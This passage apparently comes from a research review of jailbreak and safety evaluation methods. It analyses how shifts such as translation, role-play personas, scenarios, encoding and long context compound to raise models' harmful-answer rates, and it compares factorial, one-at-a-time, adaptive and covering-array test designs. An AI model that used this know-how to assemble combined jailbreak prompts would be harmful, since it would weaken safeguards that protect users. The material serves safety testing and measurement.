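A tester can avoid this by giving every cell the same number of attempts, with some randomness or varied wording, because a model set to give its most likely answer will mostly repeat itself. For conversations, scoring the final reply separately shows whether the model has become less safe or has only had more opportunities to fail. The same problem affects comparisons between attack methods. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that limits on turns and retries, and the choice of judge,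 substantially changed the ranking of multi-turn methods.

### Judge error in each cell

Most of these studies rely on a language model to label the answers. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p

When s and f are the same in all four cells, f cancels out of the interaction contrast, and the measured contrast is the true one multiplied by (s − f). In Zhou and colleagues' check of 185 answers against human labels, the main judge recognised 14 of 15 harmful answers (s) and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 170 (f). The multiplier is therefore about 0.90, so the judge would shrink any interaction by about a tenth. Their pilot study fits this pattern, because switching to a second judge raised Gemini's measured unsafe-response rate from 6.4% to 17.4% but changed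 the measured effect of translating the harmful content only from 11.5 to 9.9 points.

Judge errors that differ between cells do not cancel. If the judge wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless answers in three cells and 8.5% in the combined cell, the shifts will falsely appear to compound by almost 5 points when true rates are low. Such errors may well be most common on combined prompts, because the answers can be long, written in character and in a language the judge handles poorly.

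Published checks rarely rule this out. Aziz and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 examples and tended to label answers as refusals when they were not. The judge in *DailySafe* matched human safety labels on 89.7% of 300 conversations. Overall agreement can be high even if the judge does much worse in one language or condition. Deng and colleagues' human raters and GPT-4 both labelled English translations of the answers, so their good agreement could not reveal translation errors.

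Native speakers would have to label original answers from every cell to detect such errors. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 3.5% from one of 8.5% at two standard errors takes about 180 harmless answers per cell. Zhou and colleagues spread their 185 answers over 36 combinations of model and version, so each combination had five or six.

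## Whether shift axes can be called independent

If language, role-play, encoding and conversation length were independent, the effect of a combined shift could largely be predicted from the effects of single shifts. But "independent" can mean four different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Four meanings of independence

- Separate settings: a tester can change one axis and leave the other where it was.
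- Additive effects: the combined effect equals the sum of the single effects on a stated scale.
- Unrelated weaknesses: a model that does badly under one shift is no more likely than other models to do badly under the other.
- Separate processes: the shifts act on different processes inside the model, which separate settings cannot guarantee, since two instructions that a tester adds separately may weaken the same internal check.

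Factors that can be set separately do not necessarily have additive effects. For example, a cook can set an oven's temperature and time separately, but ten extra minutes that do nothing to a cake at 50 °C will burn it at 250 °C.

Additive effects and unrelated weaknesses are also separate from each other. The eight models below are invented, and each has a baseline of zero.

| Model | Role-play | Encoding | Both | Interaction contrast |
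|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 6% | 9% | 0 points |
| B | 6% | 12% | 18% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| D | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| E | 5% | 5% | 30% | +20 |
| F | 5% | 25% | 50% | +20 |
| G | 25% | 5% | 50% | +20 |
| H | 25% | 25% | 70% | +20 |

A tester can set the two axes separately for all eight models. In models A to D, the effects of the two shifts add exactly, but each model's encoding rate is twice its role-play rate, so either rate predicts the other perfectly. In models E to H, the role-play rate does not help predict the encoding rate, but the combined effect of the two shifts is always 20 points larger than the sum of their separate effects.

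"Weakness" under a shift can mean either the rate of harmful answers or the increase in that rate over baseline. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of plain requests, 6% in role-play and 16% in Bengali, while another has rates of 20%, 35% and 25%. The second model has higher rates under both shifts, so the weaknesses look related. But role-play adds 5 points to the first model's rate and 15 to the second's, while Bengali adds 15 to the first and 5 to the second. Differences in how safe models are in general will, on their own, make rates under any two shifts correlate.

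### What benchmark papers claim

*DACE* (2026), which trains models against an evolving attacker, labels every attack with one of 12 risk categories and one of 10 styles, giving 120 combinations. These two axes are independent only in the simplest sense, that each can be set separately. Even that depends on the attacks matching their labels, which the attacking model declares and which are audited afterwards. Risk category is also the kind of harm requested, which is not a shift axis in the sense used here.

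*SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, makes a stronger claim. It calls its families of attack, which include role-play and changes of topic, "approximately orthogonal in the vulnerability space", on the grounds that a model that resists one family may remain vulnerable to others. This does not show that the weaknesses are unrelated, since some models would resist one family and fail on another even if the weaknesses were strongly correlated. Orthogonality would require correlations close to zero across many models. A small sample cannot establish that, because with 16 models a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

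For many existing attacks, it is doubtful that the shift axes can even be set separately. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, allows a method to have several labels because a single dominant label would hide combinations. For example, the role-play instruction that Deng and colleagues used also orders the model to comply. Adding it changes two things at once, but a benchmark that labels it only as role-play will count the result as a single shift.

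Some benchmarks hold an axis fixed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers only single-turn attacks, so its results provide no evidence about whether conversation length is independent of other axes, in any of the four senses.

### A role-play prompt in eight versions

In their role-play experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the effects of a persona, a scenario and a suffix are additive. A tester can add or remove each of these parts. The persona comes before the request and gives the model a role and an assignment. The scenario places the request in a fictional situation, and the suffix sets out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four templates with these parts, using academic, military, security-exercise and historical settings. When they removed a part, they kept the wording and order of the others.

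Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B were tested under all eight combinations on 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another public test set. They produced 58,496 answers in all. A language model labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or other. It was given the request and the answer but not the role-play text. The table gives averages for the first three models.

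| Parts present | Harmful | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The persona alone adds 3.7 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers, the scenario alone adds 5.4, and the suffix alone adds 12.5. If those effects added up, the full prompt would have a rate of 35.5%, less than half its actual rate.

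The pairs do not predict the full prompt either. To estimate it from the seven other cells, add the rates for the three pairs, subtract the rates for the three single parts, and add the baseline:

50.5 + 50.9 + 65.8 − 17.7 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 117.7%

The predicted value is 117.7%, which is impossible and 37.5 points above the observed 80.2%. The observed value minus the predicted value, −37.5 points, is the three-way interaction. It measures how much the interaction contrast for any two parts changes when the third is added. The contrasts below are calculated from the eight cells.

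| Pair | Third part absent | Third part present |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and scenario | +27.4 points | −10.1 points |
| Persona and suffix | +20.7 | −16.8 |
| Scenario and suffix | +34.0 | −3.5 |

Any two of the persona, scenario and suffix compound when the third is absent and mask each other when it is present. With the same requests and models, a tester who always included a persona would conclude that the scenario and suffix are close to additive, while one who never included a persona would find strong compounding.

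The 100% limit accounts for part of the change. With the persona present, the contrast for scenario and suffix could not have exceeded +16.3 points even if the full prompt had always worked, so it had to fall by at least 17.7 points. The limit does not account for the rest of the fall, and the contrast also drops in log-odds, from +1.3 to −0.2. Saturation may explain the rest, if any two parts together already work on most of the susceptible requests.

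The parts also overlap in meaning, even though each piece of text can be set separately. The suffix contains instructions about simulation, so a prompt without the scenario text can still suggest a scenario.

With Qwen3 included, the scenario–suffix contrasts become +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 with it. Because the averages weight every model equally, Qwen3's own contrasts must be about +38 and −26. Qwen3 therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the negative contrast. It was also the closest to the ceiling, giving harmful answers to 97.3% of the AdvBench requests and 86.0% of the HarmBench requests under the full prompt.

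Combinations of shifts with similar refusal rates can differ in how often they produce harmful answers. The refusal rate is 23.6% for persona with scenario and 23.7% for scenario with suffix, but the rate of harmful answers is 15 percentage points higher for the second pair. The first pair produces many more answers that are neither harmful nor refusals, perhaps because without the suffix the model has no instructions on what to write.

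Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart, written by hand to keep the same topic, grammatical form and output format. Results for the harmless requests point to a possible problem with the harmful-answer rates. In a follow-up with two of the four templates, Chowdhury and colleagues put harmless requests inside the scenario and suffix, and the judge labelled 32–43% of the answers harmful, depending on the model. Their labelling rules count harmful content even if nobody asked for it. With the security-exercise template on Llama, about 72% of the answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 31.4% for the harmless versions. Only 14.3% of the answers to the harmless versions were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

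Some of the harmful answers in the main experiment may therefore come from the role-play text, which asks for an account of an attack, and not from the request inside it. The scenario and suffix could then compound partly because together they form a harmful request of their own. To find out how much of the compounding this explains, one could subtract the interaction contrast for the harmless requests from the contrast for the harmful ones.

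### Sampling error and doubtful labels

Chowdhury and colleagues report two kinds of uncertainty for the four-model contrasts, and they are easy to confuse.

| | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario–suffix contrast | +35.0 points | −9.2 points |
| 95% sampling interval | +32.9 to +37.0 | −11.4 to −6.9 |
| Bounds if any "other" label may be wrong | +11.4 to +51.8 | −41.8 to +12.4 |
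| Bounds if uncertain labels may be wrong too | −10.2 to +64.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

The sampling intervals come from resampling the requests 5,000 times and recalculating the contrasts each time. They measure how much the results could vary with the choice of requests. They do not account for labeling errors or for variation beyond the four models and four templates tested, so they do not show how a fifth model would behave.

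The bounds are the lowest and highest contrasts that relabelling could produce. They are not confidence intervals, and they don't measure how often the judge was wrong. The narrower bounds come from changing every "other" label to harmful or not harmful, whichever moves the contrast furthest. The wider ones do the same for the 9,302 answers that the judge marked as uncertain, 8,001 of which it had labelled harmful. The contrast would reach either end only if the judge's mistakes ran in one direction in two of the four cells and in the opposite direction in the other two.

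Both wider ranges include zero, so the labels alone do not establish the sign of either contrast. The compounding without the persona is the more secure result, because that contrast stays positive if only the "other" labels are in doubt. Under the same condition, the contrast with the persona may not be negative. The drop from the first contrast to the second is better supported than the negative sign of the second, since the narrower ranges barely overlap.

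### Requests and languages in an item-response model

Educational testers have long used item-response models to separate a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats language models as the pupils and harmful requests as the questions, with a safe response as the correct answer. It uses the 315 requests from Deng and colleagues in English and nine other languages. The 61 configurations tested were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most at four settings of randomness. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, giving about 1.9 million responses.

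Their equation for the log-odds of a safe response is

α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Four of these parameters do most of the work:

- θ is the model's general level of safety.
- β is the difficulty of the request in English, where a difficult request is one that models tend to answer unsafely.
- γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds to requests in general.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language, beyond what β and γ predict.

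The other two, α and δ, are adjustments. A request with a larger α separates safer models from less safe ones more sharply, and δ accounts for a model being safer or less safe in a given language than in English. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

As an invented example, suppose that a request has a difficulty of 1.0 in English, and that Thai generally adds 0.5 to a request's difficulty. The request should then have a difficulty of 1.5 in Thai. If its measured difficulty is 2.3, its τ for Thai is the difference, 0.8.

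τ is an interaction between the content of a request and its language. If every τ and δ were zero, request and language would add in log-odds, apart from the scaling by α. The data fit that simpler model less well. Zhang and colleagues held back a fifth of the data and measured how often the equation ranked a random safe response above a random unsafe one, where guessing would score 0.5. The full version scored 0.940 and the version without τ scored 0.888. When they held back a whole model family instead, the equation scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from simply looking up how often other models had failed on the same request in the same language.

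Anything left over ends up in τ, including mistakes in the test. Native speakers checked 945 translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in about 11%. Translation quality explained only around 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme values. One mistranslation turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming up a car. Of 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values, 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an institution that exists only in the United States. Deng and colleagues' experiment used the same set of translated requests, so such errors may also have affected its contrasts.

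The effect of language also depended on the model. The equation represents this dependence with δ, not τ. The unsafe-response rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok's rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many GPT models instead had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Poor comprehension does not explain the reversal. Only 2.2% of Grok's responses suggested that it had failed to understand the language, and after a correction for such failures, the English rate was still 6 to 9 points higher than the rates for languages with little web text.

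The figure of 22 overstates the number of separate cases because different settings of the same model behave similarly. Counting each model once leaves six of 16. A second dataset, XSafety, also gave 22 of 53 configurations, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. The requests therefore partly determine which models are weakest in English.

Switching away from English makes these models safer on plain requests, but it made both of Deng and colleagues' models less safe in 2023. A tester therefore cannot add the effect of language in one model to the effect of role-play in another. Zhang and colleagues also did not test language and role-play in combination, so the protection might disappear or reverse inside a fictional scene.

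Zhang and colleagues' data also bear on whether a model's weaknesses are related, though they cover kinds of harm rather than shift axes. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, and a single underlying factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next. On XSafety it was only 3.3 times as strong, just above their chosen threshold of 3. Testers can thus set risk categories like those in *DACE* separately, even though a model's record on one predicts its record on another. There is less evidence here than the 61 configurations suggest, again because they come from only 16 models.

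### Combined shifts in image recognition

Researchers have studied combined shifts on a far larger scale in image recognition. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, with more than 100,000 models in all. They created three kinds of shift, which a program that learns to recognise shapes can illustrate:

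- Spurious correlation: nearly all the squares in the training images are red and nearly all the hearts are blue, but colour and shape are unrelated in the test.
- Low data drift: blue shapes are rare in training but common in the test.
- Unseen data shift: the training images contain no blue shapes at all.

Accuracy usually fell further as the number of shifts grew. But adding either of the other two shifts to a spurious correlation caused almost no further loss, and a spurious correlation alone was harder than those two together. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the hardest shift tends to dominate.

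The main result, that combined shifts are worse than single ones, is compatible with masking, in which one shift hides the effect of another. If rare colours reduce accuracy alone but reduce it no further once a spurious correlation is present, the pair is subadditive, meaning that the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the separate drops. Some of this may be saturation, because guessing among three shapes is still right a third of the time, which limits how far accuracy can fall. The comparison of different numbers of shifts also relies mainly on two datasets, one of simple shapes and one of faces, because the others had too few images to keep the amounts of training data equal.

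The weaknesses were also related, since a method that improved accuracy under one shift tended to improve it under the others, even if it was designed for only one. Adding variety to the training images, such as random crops and colour changes, helped under all of the shifts.

The result about combined shifts applies only loosely to refusals. One shift dominated the others, much as a strong role-play instruction made differences between languages matter little. But Jeon and colleagues changed the training data and trained a new model for most conditions, whereas a safety tester changes only the prompt. The hardest shift in their study, a misleading link between colour and label, also has no obvious counterpart among language, role-play, encoding and conversation length.

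The outcomes differ too. Confusion raises the error rate of an image classifier, but it can lower the unsafe-response rate of a language model.

There is less reason to expect general robustness in refusals than in image recognition, where a more capable model usually copes better with every shift. Greater ability can make a language model better at refusing one kind of harmful prompt and worse at refusing another. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compared how well small models refused harmful requests with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models with higher scores were much better at refusing direct requests, but they tended to be more vulnerable to requests disguised in fluent language, probably because they follow instructions better. A model's refusal rate on direct requests may therefore predict its refusal rate under a shift poorly.

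Some evidence suggests that weaknesses on different axes are related. Of the six models listed earlier from Fu and colleagues' long-context study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash failed most often both on fragmented requests and on outright requests surrounded by long text. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation, and these two may be less safe in general.

Whether shift axes look independent could also depend on which models are tested. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that a jailbreak prompt that reliably works on one model works more often on models with the same base model than on models with a different one. A sample with several versions of the same few models would therefore count the same pattern of weaknesses many times. Weaknesses to role-play and encoding would look related if those few models happened to have both, and mutually exclusive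 if each had only one.

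## What testing one axis at a time can and cannot show

When evaluators cannot assume that shift axes are independent, what they can conclude about combined shifts depends on which combinations of settings they test. A one-axis-at-a-time design tests the baseline and each single shift, while a factorial design tests every combination or a planned fraction of them.

### The case for changing one axis at a time

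The most obvious advantage of testing one axis at a time is that it requires fewer prompts. With six axes that each have two settings, baseline and shifted, it takes 7 cells, compared with 64 to test every combination. At 400 prompts per cell, that is 2,800 prompts instead of 25,600.

The results are also easy to interpret. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, criticise mathematical modellers for changing one input at a time, but they also explain the method's appeal. If only one input changes, any change in the output must come from that input. Modellers also tend to trust their baseline, and a model is more likely to crash when several inputs change at once. The closest equivalent in a language model is a garbled or irrelevant answer, which combined shifts can make more common.

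Testing one shift at a time also helps developers locate faults. If translation into Bengali raises the unsafe-response rate from 2% to 12% and nothing else has changed, the developer knows to look at the Bengali safety data. A failure on a prompt that combines Bengali, encoding and role-play could come from any one of the three shifts, any pair of them, or all three together.

If the effects add up on a known scale, the 7 cells determine the other 57. Engineers have some reason to expect few large interactions, because in their published factorial experiments a few factors usually account for most of the variation, single effects tend to be larger than interactions, and large interactions mostly involve factors that also matter alone. But when two factors interact strongly, they usually reinforce each other.

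Refusals don't always follow the same pattern, so testers can't safely skip a pair just because one of its shifts does nothing alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, long surrounding text did measurable harm only on fragmented requests. Skipping such pairs would also have missed the extra risk in long German conversations. Skipping only the pairs in which neither shift does harm alone is safer, but redundant safeguards could still fail when the shifts are combined. Only 5–14% of Bugnot and colleagues' pairs had a stronger effect than either part alone, which offers some reassurance about typical pairs, but an attacker needs only one of the exceptions.

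### Adaptive one-at-a-time testing

A tester can reach some combinations in few runs by not returning to the baseline after every step. In an adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experiment, an engineer changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, and reverses it otherwise. The engineer then adds the next change to those already kept, so six factors still need only seven runs.

Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, compared one-factor-at-a-time experimentation with orthogonal arrays, which are balanced fractions of a factorial design. They ran simulations on 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments and mapped the expected gain against the amount of experimental error and the strength of the interactions. Frey (2008), in *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments*, says the method has a high probability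 of exploiting two-factor interactions, especially large ones. *An Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Method for Robust Parameter Design* (2008) describes a variant that changes the settings engineers control adaptively and the sources of noise by a fractional factorial design. It achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement on average in four case studies.

A safety tester who changes one axis at a time, keeping only changes that raise the unsafe-response rate, can get very different results depending on the order. In Fu and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 0% at baseline, 0% with long surrounding text, 16% with fragmented requests and 58% with both. A tester who fragments the requests first gets 16%, keeps that change, then adds the long text and reaches 58%. A tester who adds the long text first sees no increase, removes it, then fragments the requests and finishes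 at 16%.

Starting from the worst single shift would avoid this problem. With six axes, the tester could measure the usual seven cells, take the worst shift, and add the other five one at a time, keeping each one that raises the rate. That takes 12 cells. It can still miss a pair that is harmful only without a shift the tester has kept.

Noise is a more serious limitation. With 100 requests per cell, the difference between rates of 2% and 4% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so whether such a change is kept would depend largely on chance. Frey and colleagues also judged the method by the improvement it achieved, not by how accurately it estimated each factor's effect. The method is better suited to finding dangerous combinations than to reporting how shifts combine.

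### Objections from agriculture and modelling

The main objections to one-at-a-time experiments are about a century old. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) promoted factorial experiments to agricultural researchers. Fisher later described the paper as his first attempt to set out rational principles for experiments that needed greater precision and a valid estimate of error.

Factorial designs are more precise because they use every observation for every comparison. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a textbook chapter, describes this as recycling the subjects. Suppose that a one-axis-at-a-time test has n prompts per cell and that each answer has variance v. The effect of a shift is the difference between two cells, so its variance is 2v/n. In a balanced factorial design with N prompts in total, half the prompts have the shift and half do not, so the variance is

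v/(N/2) + v/(N/2) = 4v/N

The two variances are equal when N = 2n, however many axes there are. With six axes and n = 400, the factorial design needs 800 prompts to match the precision that one-at-a-time testing gets from 2,800. That puts 12 or 13 prompts in each of its 64 cells.

The factorial design estimates a shift's average effect over all settings of the other axes, which equals its effect at baseline only if the axes don't interact. Each cell also gets only twelve or thirteen prompts, too few to show much about that cell alone. The calculated saving leaves out the work of preparing 64 kinds of prompt, which may take more effort than running them.

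The other reason to run factorial experiments is to detect interactions. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of course notes, gives the example of manure whose effect depends on the type of corn. A farmer who tests manure on only one type would not discover this. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel considers one-at-a-time experiments economical when random error is small compared with the expected effects, but warns that two-factor interactions may bias their estimates. He suggests adding a few runs at a time, first to separate the single effects from the interactions and then to estimate each interaction. A safety tester could do the same by adding the most worrying pairs of shifts to an existing single-shift evaluation.

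In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box imagines a game in which one player chooses an experimental strategy and a devil's advocate chooses the system to be explored. The devil's advocate picks a system with large interactions if the player varies one factor at a time, and one with large three-factor interactions if the player uses a fractional factorial. An industrial process has no opponent choosing how it behaves, but people who attack language models do look for combinations that evaluators have left out.

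*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how little of the input space is covered by changing one input at a time. Suppose each input to a mathematical model varies along one axis of a cube centred on the baseline. Moving one input at a time to its limits reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All of these points lie on or inside a sphere that just touches the faces. The sphere fills about half the cube in three dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. Saltelli and colleagues point out that the real coverage is even smaller, because changing one input at a time explores only a cross inside the sphere.

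This argument applies only loosely to refusals, since most shift axes have separate settings and no natural centre. With ten two-setting axes, testing one axis at a time covers 11 of 1,024 cells, or 1.1%. Covering so few cells does not necessarily lead to a large error, because 11 would be enough if a model's behaviour were additive. Saltelli and colleagues make the same exception for models proved to be linear, but nobody has proved this for refusals.

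Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, cite an analysis of papers from 2014 which found that only 4% of those with a sensitivity analysis varied inputs together. Their method needs no more runs per starting point than a one-at-a-time test. Applied to prompts, it would start from a random combination of axis settings, change each axis in turn, and repeat from other random combinations. With six axes, each starting point needs seven cells. If the same change has very different effects from different starting points, that axis interacts with at least one other axis, though the method does not identify which one.

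The usual summary of such results is the share of variance each effect explains, which can make a dangerous interaction look minor. With the invented rates of 2%, 10%, 12% and 35%, the interaction adds 15 points to the combined rate but accounts for only 9% of the variance among the four cells.

### What single-shift rates leave open

Testing one axis at a time measures each shift's effect only at the baseline. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiment, adding the persona to plain requests raised the rate of harmful answers by 3.7 points. Adding it raised the rate by 31.2 points when the scenario was already present, 24.5 with the suffix, and 14.4 with both. Testing the persona alone would have shown only the 3.7-point increase.

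The combined rate p11 could be as high as 100%, whatever the baseline rate p00 and the single-shift rates p10 and p01 are. A model may refuse a request under each shift alone but answer it when both are applied together, and this could be true of every request it refuses.

They put no lower limit on p11 either, unless the tester assumes that a second shift never protects. Under that assumption, any request that draws a harmful answer with one shift also draws one with both, so

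p11 ≥ the larger of p10 and p01

A tester who used the same requests in both cells can set a higher lower bound on p11. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, role-play works on requests 1 to 10 and a change of language works on requests 5 to 16. At least one shift works on 16 requests, so p11 would be at least 16%, rather than at least the 12% that the change of language achieves alone.

But adding a second shift sometimes makes a model safer, as phonetic spelling did for Llama 4 Maverick with a persona. Without an assumption about how the shifts combine, the rate for an untested combination could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

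Even if we assume the shifts do not interact, the predicted rate for a combination depends on the scale used to add their effects. Suppose the baseline rate is 1% and each of six shifts alone raises it to 3%. For any two shifts, adding the effects in percentage points predicts 5%, while adding them in log-odds predicts 8.7%. For all six, the predictions are much further apart, at 13% and 89%. The seven measured rates, one for the baseline and one for each shift, cannot show which prediction is right.

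Testing every pair of shifts would show how each pair interacts, but not how three or more shifts interact. The role-play experiment had a large three-way interaction, which testing only pairs could not have revealed.

### Testing a planned fraction of the combinations

Between 7 cells and 64 there are several compromises. The table assumes six axes with two settings each.

| Design | Cells | What a tester can estimate |
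|---|---|---|
| One axis at a time | 7 | Each shift's effect at baseline |
| Baseline, single shifts and all pairs | 22 | Also each pair's interaction, with the other four axes at baseline |
| Quarter of the factorial | 16 | Average effects, if three-way and larger interactions are negligible |
| Half of the factorial | 32 | Also average pair interactions, if those among four or more axes are negligible |
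| Full factorial | 64 | All effects and interactions |

The 22 cells are the baseline, 6 single shifts and 15 pairs. Real axes have more settings, so the number of cells grows quickly. In the earlier example with 2,500 combinations, testing the baseline, the single shifts and every pair of shifted settings takes 268 cells.

A fractional factorial saves cells by giving up the ability to separate certain effects, which statisticians call confounding. Chowdhury and colleagues' eight cells make it easy to see what happens. Suppose that they had tested only the persona alone (17.7%), the scenario alone (19.3%), the suffix alone (26.4%) and all three together (80.2%). This is a balanced half of the design, in which each part is present in two cells and absent from two. The persona's estimated effect would be

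(17.7 + 80.2)/2 − (19.3 + 26.4)/2 = 26.1 points

With the other four cells, the same calculation gives 10.9 points. The full design gives 18.5, halfway between the two half-design estimates. Each half mixes the persona's average effect with the interaction between the scenario and the suffix, which raises the estimate by 7.6 points in one half and lowers it by 7.6 in the other. A tester who ran only one half could not tell how much of the result came from the persona.

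With more axes, a tester can choose which fraction of the combinations to test so that the effects of interest mix only with interactions among many axes. Those interactions are usually small in engineering, but the three-way interaction of −37.5 points in the role-play experiment is a reason to be cautious about assuming the same for language models. The quarter design in the table would mix interactions of that size with the average effects of single shifts.

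### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem, because a program may crash only when two particular settings occur together. They often use a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. For six axes with two settings each, a covering array needs only six cells, one fewer than testing one axis at a time.

| Cell | Shifts present |
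|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Language, role-play, fragmented request, long surrounding text |
| 3 | Language, encoding, conversation length, long surrounding text |
| 4 | Language, conversation length, fragmented request |
| 5 | Role-play, encoding, conversation length |
| 6 | Role-play, encoding, fragmented request, long surrounding text |

Each pair of shifts occurs together in at least one of these cells. For example, role-play and conversation length are both present in cell 5 and both absent from cell 1, while cells 2 and 3 each have only one of them. The example with ten languages and 2,500 combinations needs only 100 cells, which is the minimum because ten languages and ten framings already make 100 pairs.

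A covering array is good for finding failures but cannot measure how shifts interact, because six rates are not enough to estimate six single effects and 15 pair interactions. If cell 2 has a high rate, the cause could be any of its four shifts or any combination. To find the cause, the tester would have to remove the shifts one at a time, which is one-axis-at-a-time testing from the failing prompt instead of the baseline.

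Masking is a bigger problem in tests of refusals than in most software tests. A bug triggered by two settings together will normally crash a program whatever the other settings are. In cell 2, though, a dangerous combination of language and role-play would go unnoticed if the fragments or the long text made the prompt unreadable. A low rate in a covering array is therefore weak evidence that the pairs in it are safe, and adding a separate cell for each important pair is worth the extra testing.

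### How many prompts an interaction needs

Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. In a balanced two-by-two design with n prompts per cell and variance v per answer, the average effect of role-play is

½[(p10 − p00) + (p11 − p01)]

In a two-by-two test with n prompts per cell and variance v per prompt, the estimated average effect of one shift has variance v/n, one quarter of the sum of the four cell variances. The interaction contrast is not halved, so its variance is the full sum, 4v/n, and its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many prompts as detecting the average effect, and an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

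Singhania and colleagues' results for English and Japanese provide realistic rates of 21%, 36%, 34% and 62%, with a contrast of 13 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the number of separate prompts per cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p00(1−p00) + p10(1−p10) + p01(1−p01) + p11(1−p11)] / 0.13²

The sum in square brackets is 0.856, which makes n about 400 and the total about 1,600 prompts. The effect of Japanese at turn 1 is also 13 points, but detecting it takes only about 180 prompts in each of two cells. With 100 prompts per cell, a test at these rates could reliably detect only contrasts of about 26 points or more.

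The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the contrast shrinks. At the same rates, detecting a contrast of 5 points would take about 2,700 prompts per cell. Low rates help because they vary less, but the contrasts between them also tend to be smaller. For a well-defended model with rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 5%, detecting the contrast of 2 points takes about 1,900 prompts per cell.

Using the same requests in every cell can reduce these numbers considerably. In almost every cell, a model refuses some blatant requests and answers some borderline ones. If each cell has separate requests, one may get more borderline ones by chance, but using the same requests mostly cancels these differences. If answers to the same request have a correlation of r between any two cells, the number of requests needed is multiplied by about 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the Japanese example needs about 200 requests, each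 in all four versions, or 800 prompts instead of 1,600.

To benefit from this, the tester has to analyse the results request by request. Each request has four results, scored 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, and the tester calculates a contrast from them. The average of these contrasts is the overall contrast, and their spread gives its standard error. Translations or rewordings of one request do not count as new requests, so the tester should group them when calculating the standard error.

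Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Six axes give 15 pairs, and if none of them interacts, testing each at the 5% level will still flag 0.75 pairs on average. The largest contrast is likely to be an overestimate, since chance helped make it the largest. Retesting the flagged pairs on new requests addresses both problems.

### Three recent designs

In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) used a two-by-two design that they fixed before generating the results. They tested whether a model abandons a correct answer, not whether it refuses. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages. When a model was right, an English follow-up presented a wrong answer as either possible or correct, with or without an instruction to check independently. They ran the same 1,415 cases through all four conditions in three wordings. The rates below show how often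 the model switched to the wrong answer.

| | No instruction to check | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer suggested | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answer asserted | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Testing one change at a time would have been misleading here. Alone, asserting the wrong answer raises the starting rate of 54.1% by 20.6 points, and the instruction to check lowers it by 27.3 points. Adding these effects gives a predicted rate of 47.4%, so the instruction appears to outweigh the assertion. The actual rate with both changes is 67.0%. The published interaction is +19.7 points (95% interval 17.5 to 22.0), and it is also positive in log-odds.

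The 1,415 cases come from 100 questions, so Awuni and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions. The interval for the interaction is only 1.1 times as wide as the one for the average effect of assertion, and 1.6 times as wide as the one for the instruction to check. The factor of two assumes independent answers with equal variance, and reusing the same cases seems to have lowered the ratio here.

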